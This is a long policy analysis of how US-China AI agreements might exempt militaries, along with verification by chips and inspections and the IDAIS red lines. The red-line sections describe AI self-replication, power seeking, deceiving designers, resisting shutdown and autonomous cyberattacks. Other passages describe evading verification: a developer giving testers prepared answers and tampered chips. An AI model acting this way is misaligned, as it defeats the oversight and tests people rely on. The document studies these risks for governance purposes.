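The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the clearest precedent for dividing a rule by user. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that "prohibit any non-State actor" from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so scientists at American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories fall outside the ban. Another paragraph preserves states' existing rights and duties under the treaties on these weapons, so the exemption does not permit anyone to make nerve gas.

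The United States and China both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540. According to Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), the resolution started mainly as a plan to counter the spread of weapons and became a narrower code of conduct that the Council's five permanent members could accept.

The exemption is only partial, because states must still account for and secure dangerous materials in production, use, storage and transport, and the text makes no exception for military stocks. An AI agreement could similarly let a cyber command keep a model that attacks networks but require it to guard the model's weights against theft. This would be a small burden on the command, which presumably doesn't want to lose the model, and would give the rival state some protection from anyone who might steal it.

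The resolution also forbids states from giving "any form of support" to private actors who seek these weapons. A similar clause on cyberattacks would stop a ministry from lending its AI tools to a criminal gang. The ministry could reply that the gang worked under its lawful authority, but it would then lose the deniability that makes proxies useful.

American and Chinese experts still find it easy to agree on dividing a rule by user. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly urged governments to make preventing "non-state actor misuse" of modern biotechnology a shared priority (NTI and CACDA, 2026), though neither organisation can commit its government.

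The armed-forces clause in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005) is narrower. The convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill. Article 4 exempts what the "military forces of a State" do "in the exercise of their official duties", but only to the extent that other rules of international law govern it. The exemption doesn't protect a soldier who steals plutonium to sell to terrorists. It doesn't protect a deniable proxy either, because the convention counts civilian helpers as military forces only if they are under the forces' "formal command, control and responsibility".

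The same wording would work poorly for cyber operations. Few clear rules of international law govern spying in peacetime, so lawyers could keep disputing whether the exemption applied. The clause also covers armed forces but does not mention civilian intelligence services. The NSA might qualify because it is part of the US Defense Department, while China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian body, probably would not, so China would be very unlikely to sign.

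Article 4 of the convention answers the worry that exempting military activities amounts to approving them. It says that the exemption does not condone or legalise those activities, and that the convention does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could say the same about cyber operations, so that a government could sign it without endorsing its rival's hacking.

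### Exempting national security work

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bases its military exemption on a system's purpose. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". A private drone maker can therefore qualify, and a defence ministry doesn't qualify automatically. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies still has to comply. Part of the official explanation, in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, is that public international law already governs military activity.

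The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy (2024) is more loosely worded. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as they respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. A state may therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

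An EU document reproduced by EU Monitor sets the two exemptions side by side, and "related to" is much broader than "exclusively for". A police system that watches protesters could be related to national security while serving several other purposes. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's clause a "blanket exemption" and objects that it applies whatever type of organisation does the work, even though private companies build and run so much AI. The objection is fair for a human rights treaty, whose main purpose is to restrain governments, but weaker for a rule meant to stop terrorists.

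An exemption can also be limited to a specific task. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Its recitals preserve lawful work by authorities investigating such crimes and by testers checking that systems comply, but no government department gets a general exemption. A cyber rule could likewise exempt authorised tests of a state's own networks without exempting everything a cyber command does.

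With any division by purpose, the purpose often becomes clear only after the harm has occurred. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that prohibitions there address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that enforcement therefore "waits on harm". The 2015 promise on trade secrets suggests that the wait may be even longer between rivals.

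### Exempting military systems and unlisted places

Civil aviation offers a precedent for dividing by system. The 1944 Chicago Convention, to which the United States and China both belong, applies to civil aircraft but not to "state aircraft", a category that includes aircraft in military, customs and police service. Governments must still have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their state aircraft.

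*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions, instead of individual companies, if their oversight of civilian AI met common minimum standards. States would then ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if the supply chain involved AI, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

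The scheme relies on access to foreign markets for enforcement, and that access matters much more to companies than to armies, so limiting the scheme to civilian AI makes sense. The limit also spares the organisation disputes with defence ministries over secrets. But an AI model is easier to convert to military use than an airliner. The US military ran Claude, a commercial model, on its classified networks, so the same weights can serve both civilian and military purposes.

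If a rule covers a list of places, nobody has to decide what kind of system a model is. Nuclear inspections have worked this way for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the recognised nuclear-weapon states, but the United States and China each offered civilian facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, under agreements in force since 1980 and 1989, and kept their military sites out. In 2006 India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. Critics objected that imported fuel for the listed reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons.

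Exempt data centres could help a state's army in the same way. If the state moved its civilian work onto imported chips in listed centres, it could keep more of its other chips for the army.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Finding unlisted centres is harder. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings, partly because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

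Suppose inspectors can account for 98 per cent of a country's one million AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale development as taking thousands of advanced chips for several months, so the missing 20,000 would be enough. If military centres are exempt, the government can also explain any missing chip by saying that the army has it. An agreement that divides by place would therefore need each state to declare at least how many chips its exempt centres hold, and armies may regard even that number as secret.

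### What an exemption costs

How much protection an exemption removes depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a country has 80 civilian AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and 20 military systems, each with a 4 per cent chance because commanders run them in a hurry. It can expect 0.8 accidents a year from each group, or 1.6 in all. A safety rule that prevents 90 per cent of accidents would cut the total to 0.16 if it covered every system. If the military were exempt, the total would fall only to 0.88, and the rule would prevent half as many accidents. The same exemption would barely weaken a rule against helping terrorists.

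The loss would grow if governments took over the leading laboratories. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in major future AI projects. An exemption for the state would then cover the most capable systems, and the rule would apply only to weaker ones.

A private laboratory that wants to use a forbidden training method might also relabel its work, by signing a defence contract for the same research and claiming a national security exemption. Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, describes how hard it is in practice to distinguish national security from public security under the AI Act, so police work could be moved under the exemption too. A treaty could make such relabelling harder by requiring a ministry to accept responsibility in writing for each exempt project, much as the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires formal command. That would stop a company from exempting itself,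 but a ministry that wanted to help the company could still do so.

A rival that tests the public version of a model may learn little about the government's version, which could have almost the same weights but none of the refusals. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and give them prepared answers. Even honest answers wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model.

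Scher and Thiergart describe a partial remedy. Both governments would approve the code for a test and run it in a secure computing environment that hides each government's secrets from the other. The environment could also confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But the army would first have to admit that it had its own version and submit it for testing, and Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

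None of this is a serious problem for a rule that only protects the public from private misuse. To learn whether a terrorist can get help from a Chinese company's model, the United States needs to know about the versions a terrorist can access, and about the army's version only if it might leak.

### Checking civilian and military computing separately

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an exemption needn't leave military computing completely hidden. They propose chips that can prove claims about their own activity, which could serve different purposes in exempt and non-exempt computing.

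On the civilian side, every powerful data-centre chip could provide evidence that it either complies with the common rules or isn't running AI. Together, this evidence would help show that a state isn't using supposedly civilian chips for forbidden military work. Aarne and Petrie think states might not need it if their intelligence agencies could already find the relevant military sites.

On the military side, the chips would prove only a few chosen facts. A military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a short statement of compliance that a rival could verify. A laboratory with dangerous biological data could prove that it wasn't training a powerful AI model on them, without revealing what it was studying. This would suit common-interest properties well, because a state could show, for example, that its military models had passed an agreed test for resisting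 shutdown while keeping everything else about the models secret.

A civilian model could still leak into an exempt facility. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on about one finished chip in every 1,000. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, the testers would have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). With a single tampered chip, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised chip may be enough to extract a powerful model. Secret training on a large scale, which would need many tampered chips, is therefore easier to catch than a single theft, which may need only one. Tampering in the factory is only one route, and Aarne and Petrie would add inspections and other safeguards.

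They also suggest that states might be satisfied with checking only published models, because a company is unlikely to spend huge sums on a model it can't sell. That assumption looks less safe in 2026, because this year's cryptographic discoveries came from unreleased models and a government may pay for a model that nobody will sell.

Several parts of the scheme are still speculative, as Aarne and Petrie say themselves:

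- Chips inside weapons might enforce a promise, for instance that a drone waits for a person's approval. Nobody has shown how to turn such promises into rules a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war starts.
- A civilian chip might detect that it is in a military drone and switch itself off. In practice a chip can hardly tell that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.
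- A drone might refuse to take part in an attack but agree to defend. Aarne and Petrie rank this among their most speculative ideas, and even people disagree about whether a strike on an enemy's missile base is defensive.

All three ideas require a machine to recognise a purpose. Aarne and Petrie find more broadly that harmful intent usually lies in what someone does with a result, so a chip can't detect it from the computation. Hardware may therefore help with a rule split by system or place, but it will do much less for one split by purpose.

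### Dividing the Beijing red lines

The best-known list of AI red lines that Chinese and Western experts have signed together does not exempt states. It came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together senior scientists and governance experts. According to AI Safety in China, its 24 signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists then met senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about the statement. The statement is not binding, so the officials took on no obligations by welcoming it.

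IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The table classifies each by the test for common-interest properties and rewrites each mixed one as two clauses.

| Red line | Key words | Kind of property | Clause for everyone, including armed forces | Clause for the states to settle separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
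| Self-replication or self-improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Mixed | No AI system copies itself, improves itself or builds a successor unless a responsible person has approved it | How much of the approved work people must do themselves |
| Power seeking | "unduly increase its power and influence" | Common-interest | As written | None |
| Weapons assistance | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | Mixed | No AI system helps anyone design biological or chemical weapons, or helps anyone design nuclear weapons outside the recognised nuclear states' own programmes | How far AI may help those states with their own nuclear weapons |
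| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Mixed | No AI system carries out such an attack for a private user, or without a responsible operator's authority | Which targets the states' own autonomous attacks must avoid |
| Deception | "cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it could or would cross the other lines | Common-interest | As written, if "regulators" means the state's own | None |

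The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on harmful uses of AI by people from those on harmful behaviour by AI systems. This distinction explains much of the table, because a state loses little when its own systems can't seek power or deceive their designers, but may lose a lot when they can't help its people with weapons or cyberattacks.

The red line on self-replication and self-improvement requires both human approval and human assistance. Both states should want the approval requirement, even for military systems. The assistance requirement is more difficult because it forbids AI systems from designing their own successors without human help, even if a person has approved the project. The red line explicitly covers "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A government that expected automated research to produce better weapons would lose time if it obeyed this rule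 and its rival did not.

Separating approval from assistance makes the first clause easy to accept, but it also means that approval requires very little. One signature could start a chain of 20 successors that the person who signed doesn't understand. If the main danger is that AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, the first clause leaves most of that danger in place.

**Power seeking.** This red line concerns the AI system's own power, so it doesn't stop a state from seeking power with AI's help. No army wants a system that acquires money, computers or authority its commanders never meant it to have. But the red line only bars a system from "unduly" increasing its power, and "unduly" is vague. A cyber agent that takes control of an enemy's server on orders has increased its own influence, so a military lawyer would want "unduly" to mean "beyond what its operator has authorised".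 On that reading, the red line would not cover an official who used obedient AI systems to seize power at home.

**Weapons assistance.** The line is mixed because the word "actors" includes the scientists who maintain American and Chinese warheads. The rewritten version keeps the ban on violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions and limits the nuclear exemption to the five recognised nuclear states. But it allows a model that can help design a warhead, and a thief or a disloyal scientist could take that model abroad. Other countries would also see it as one more nuclear rule that binds them and exempts the five.

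The original line on cyberattacks already leaves out much spying, since secretly reading a foreign ministry's mail may cause no "serious financial losses". But it forbids the kind of automated attack that a cyber command might want to use in a war. The two-clause version allows those attacks and leaves the states to agree on protected targets, such as hospitals. It loses protection against theft, because criminals may later steal a weapon that a state was allowed to build, as the WannaCry attack showed.

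The line on deception is already narrow because it protects only an AI system's designers and regulators, so an army may still use AI to mislead an enemy. Each state needs its own systems to be honest more than its rival needs them to be. If "regulators" included foreign inspectors, the line would become mixed, because it would stop an army from using its AI to hide abilities from a rival. Restricting the word to a state's own regulators solves this, but gives the rival no promise of honesty. The line also refers to the other four, so narrowing them narrows what a system must be honest about.

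The rewriting also weakens the statement, which says that no system should "be able to" copy itself or carry out a serious cyberattack. The new clauses only forbid systems to do so without permission. A system with these abilities is still dangerous if someone steals its weights or trains away its refusals. But it is probably too late to ban the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked without human direction, and a ban would now require a state to give up models it already has.

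### The case for leaving the lines whole

The risk of military accidents is a strong reason to keep armed forces subject to the rules on copying, power seeking and deception. The rewritten versions do this, but negotiators who start granting exemptions for weapons may find it hard to refuse others.

Undivided rules are also easier to test. To find out whether a system can carry out a serious cyberattack, an evaluator needs only the system. To apply the divided rule, the evaluator must also know who is using the system, on whose authority and against which target. IDAIS calls for developers to prove that their systems won't cross the lines, and for access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. If states exempt their own projects, auditors won't be able to examine any project that a government says is a matter of national security.

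Finally, an exemption may outlast the reasons for it. Once the two governments agree in writing that their own forces may use autonomous cyberattacks, officials who want to keep that option can cite the agreement. A statement that the agreement condones nothing, like the one in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, would answer them legally but probably carry little political weight.

The scientists have recently put more emphasis on private attackers. The same series of dialogues met in London on April 17–19, 2026, according to the Tsinghua research institute AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the new declaration warns that non-state actors with little technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The declaration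 asks states to treat the spread of such capabilities as a common threat. This looks like a division by user, although the declaration also warns about loss of control, and the scientists may have focused on private attackers because the attacks had become urgent.

States could keep the Beijing lines whole without letting foreign inspectors into military laboratories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a later statement in the series, would have developers show their own country's authorities that they won't cross the lines. The US government could examine the Pentagon's systems and the Chinese government its army's, each with full access to secrets. That should work for unauthorised copying, power seeking and deception, which each government has its own reasons to check for carefully. It is less likely to work for nuclear design and cyberattacks, because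 the examiners would work for the government that wanted the weapon.

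## Whether rivals will negotiate only over shared interests

Splitting a rule separates what both governments can accept from what at least one would accept only in return for something. Some analysts want Washington and Beijing to discuss only the first part. Others point out that the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over weapons both valued, and want similar bargains over AI. A third group doubts that anyone can keep the two parts separate, because even a rule aimed at terrorists will help one state more than the other.

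### Talks without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander propose the narrowest agenda. Experts from both governments would meet regularly and show each other how they test for and reduce a few risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would decide which safeguards to adopt without requiring the other to promise the same. MacCarthy and Schonander call this arrangement "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

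In effect, they would limit the talks to safeguards that each government wants for its own reasons. Such a government gains nothing by cheating, so the other side needs no inspectors. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. They think each government already wanted to follow that policy, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

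MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure over open models out of the talks. China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington encourages open models at home. Both writers also reject two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the talks have built some trust.

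Xiao proposes a broader agenda with three parts: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as harm to children and lost jobs. Xiao expects misuse to offer the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and systemic risks to be the least politically sensitive. But Xiao also suggests that the governments avoid new sanctions just before a session. That would be a small political concession for technical talks, and it shows how hard it is to keep those talks separate from the rest of the relationship.

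Shared interests could extend to the most powerful systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so every state has a reason to spread methods for keeping one under control. But an agenda limited to shared interests does little about what the two militaries fear from each other. For example, both countries could test their models thoroughly and still hide cyber weapons in each other's power grids.

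### Trading one restraint for another

Rivals can also agree to limits that neither would accept alone, if each fears the other's use of a weapon more than it values its own use of it. They would miss such trades if they negotiated only over shared interests.

The most ambitious proposal for such a trade comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades. The treaty measures training runs by the total number of calculations:

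- It bans runs above 10²⁴ calculations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Research that would lead towards superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify, is also restricted.

The chip limit supports the training limits by slowing down secret training. An H100 running at half its rated speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A secret laboratory that wanted to break the ban quickly would therefore need many more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

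Both states would give up a lot under the treaty. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead, industry would face costs, and inspections could leak secrets. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so it would have little reason to do so.

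They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Whether the treaty would serve a common interest depends mostly on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. If both governments expected superintelligence to kill everyone, each would want to stop its own project as well as its rival's. If they expected superintelligence mainly to help win wars, the same treaty would limit each government's own military advantage.

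Governments would also want to know how they could leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for resuming development. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

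### Who gains more

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, not only whether both will gain. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed this idea as a formula, *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is the value of the deal to a state, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state cares about the difference between the two gains.

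Suppose joint work on making AI agents reliable is worth 4 to the United States and 10 to China, because doubts about reliability have held China's army back more. If the United States gives China's extra gain of 6 a weight *k* of 0.5, the deal is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to the United States, and it should agree. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −2, and it should refuse even though the work would make it safer. Hardly any safeguard helps two states equally, so a state could raise this objection to almost any of them.

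Even dialogue can give one side an advantage. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argues for the dialogue partly because it would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials who read that might reasonably send fewer engineers to the talks.

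CNAS raises a different problem, that a narrow agenda may leave out the main danger. It attributes the most significant risks of Chinese AI to China's political system, in which the Communist Party uses AI for military power, cyber operations, surveillance and influence abroad. An agreement about criminals and accidents would barely affect these uses. CNAS's six recommendations call for testing Chinese models, publishing the results, warning users, advising cloud companies and working with allies, and none involves an agreement with Beijing.

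NIPP, an American defence think tank, is just as sceptical of broader bargains (NIPP, 2026). It ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and complains that the United States often keeps observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped.

Grieco's formula also shows when concern about relative gains is too weak to block a deal. If common guardrails against bioterrorism are worth 7 to the United States and 9 to China, the United States would refuse them only if *k* exceeded 3.5. What a state can do with its gain probably matters too. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that relative gains worry states when the side that gains more could use its gain to attack. Guardrails against bioterrorism would not give China a new weapon, but research that makes drones more reliable might.

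CNAS wants to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. By that standard, a Chinese model that refuses to help terrorists is an improvement no matter which country is ahead. So the boundary between shared interests and military advantage is clear enough for these refusals, but much less clear for techniques that make agents both safer and more capable.

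### What the Cold War treaties limited

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over more than their shared interests. Several of their nuclear treaties limited weapons that one or both of them valued.

| Agreement | What the two sides gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences for the whole country; each could defend two sites, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
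| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | New launchers for land-based long-range missiles | It expired in 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Some launchers or bombers | The United States never ratified it and dropped its limits in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
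| START, 1991 | About 30 per cent of the delivery vehicles it covered and 40 per cent of warheads | It expired in 2009; its successor, New START, ran out in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty went further than the Nixon administration had first intended. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and Henry Kissinger wanted a limited missile defence, particularly for missile sites in the northern plains. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office for that year's summit, predicted that critics would call what remained of that defence worthless.

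*The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that the administration combined several aims in the treaty. The paper lists gaining an advantage over a rival as one of the main purposes of arms control, along with disarmament and stability. Competition over relative gains can therefore lead a state to negotiate, if it hopes to limit the weapons in which its rival is stronger.

The INF Treaty shows that an unequal deal can suit both sides. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but the treaty removed a more direct threat to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The American missiles in Western Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty mostly threatened America's allies.

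The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The convention looks like an agreement over a shared interest because the United States had already renounced germ weapons, and American officials thought the ban took away nothing of value. Soviet officials evidently disagreed, but the convention had no inspections that might have revealed this. So a government that would accept a limit unilaterally can't assume that its rival would too.

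Every nuclear treaty in the table has ended, but the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. NIPP would say that they also restrained the side that complied. Both can be true, and a state deciding whether to sign has to estimate how long the other side will observe the limits.

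Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Other countries may likewise see a US-China deal to keep dangerous AI from third parties as a way to protect US and Chinese dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading further. A government that still hopes for a decisive lead in AI may not feel vulnerable enough to bargain.

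### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races waste so much money that agreements to limit them ought to be common. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to keep the same balance of power at a lower cost. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting in enough inspectors.

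In this model, one state may secretly arm, and another may respond by building up its own forces or attacking. For a deal to work, inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Inspections that are better at catching cheating can therefore also put the inspected state in more danger.

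Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. Inspections would deter the state if the chance of catching it were above 40 per cent. Visits to commercial data centres might give inspectors a 30 per cent chance. Adding military data centres might raise that to 60 per cent but also show inspectors which foreign networks the state's cyber command has entered. The two states make no deal, because inspecting only commercial centres would not stop cheating and inspecting military ones as well would reveal too much to be acceptable.

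In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspections, the other state would learn of a breach immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods:

- **Iraq after 1991.** American spies had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. To prove that he had no banned weapons, he would have had to open his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. He obstructed the inspectors although he had ended his weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.
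- **Between the world wars.** The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production and only inspections could have tracked this. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.
- **The Cold War.** Talks on a nuclear freeze failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count launchers without inspectors. The INF missiles moved around and needed inspections. American officials first proposed access to any site at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept this themselves. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles.

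These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the inspection problem was not their only cause. Coe and Vaynman show that the problem arose in each period and is consistent with which deals succeeded. They also treat the naval treaties as a case where spying worked, but Robert Kaufman, a historian of those treaties, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

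AI has both civilian and military uses, as the aircraft industry does and a battleship does not. The same data centre can serve a hospital and an army, and Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships for this reason. The problem is acute for the draft superintelligence treaty because 16 H100 chips fit into two ordinary servers, and inspectors might need access to almost any building to be sure that nobody had a third. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and note that verification has worked best where such distinctions were easy. Their expectation seems doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence sell the same models to the public.

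*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a US-China pause can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In one version of its model, halving the cost keeps the pause viable for nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. Coe and Vaynman consider inspectors' budgets trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. The two accounts are compatible if the cost of monitoring includes the secrets it reveals.

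Better sensors would help, as satellites did. A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying would also help, if both governments trusted it to be honest and to keep out spies. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find agreement easier, because outsiders already know more about them. China's secrecy makes agreement harder, and the United States would worry that Chinese inspectors were learning about its companies.

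Safety properties that both rivals want largely avoid the inspection problem. A state that wants its own AI to obey shutdown orders has little reason to break a promise to build it that way, so its rival can accept much weaker evidence of compliance. This is a better reason to start negotiations with such properties than the hope that agreeing on them will build trust.

### Agreements that ask for little

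Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment because they mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. Compliance with easy agreements therefore doesn't show that harder ones would hold without enforcement. They compare scholars who overlook this to a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that these orchestras chose easier music.

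They call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper treaty creates a stronger temptation to cheat and so needs a heavier punishment. In their illustration, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a breach brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

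SALT was shallow by this standard. The first agreement froze land-based launchers at their current number, counting those the Soviet Union was already building, and let both sides add missiles on submarines. The second would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both militaries already planned. The INF and START treaties were deeper. Downs and colleagues still hesitate to call them proof that deep agreements can work without enforcement, because the Soviet system was changing so quickly. A general weakness of their measure is that nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty.

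By its own account, the United States did not have to change its behavior under the 2015 cyber understanding with China, but the understanding did require some change from China. Similarly, a promise that AI models will refuse to help make pathogens would require little change from developers that already train their models to refuse, and more from a company that has to delay releasing its weights.

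Shallow agreements can also distract governments from harder work. *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, a Cold War critique, argues that leaders win acclaim for an agreement even if it barely affects either side's plans. A summit announcement about AI is therefore weak evidence that anyone will behave differently.

Even so, a shallow agreement can change what states do. In the accident case during a race, a state should adopt a safeguard only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds. If a public promise and regular reports raised each state's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent, both would adopt the safeguard, even though the agreement required only what they already preferred to do together.

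A written promise might also restrain later leaders, at least a little. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that officials and their intentions change, and that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful. A promise that requires no sacrifice in 2026 could require a large one later, and then the two states would need the monitoring they had skipped.

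Compliance also depends on the form of a rule. Downs and colleagues describe an international limit on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, which many ships exceeded by three to thirty times from 1954 to 1978. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An AI agreement could similarly require developers to isolate their test environments and show a certificate before selling models abroad. That would work for companies, but an army that doesn't export its models would lose no sales by ignoring the rule.

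### Paying the state that loses more

Some limits would help one state and hurt the other, so the state that loses would agree only if compensated. Suppose two states consider a joint ban on a military use of AI. State A would give up a use worth 2 and avoid a harm of 4, for a gain of 2. State B would give up a use worth 5 and also avoid a harm of 4, for a loss of 1, so it would refuse without compensation.

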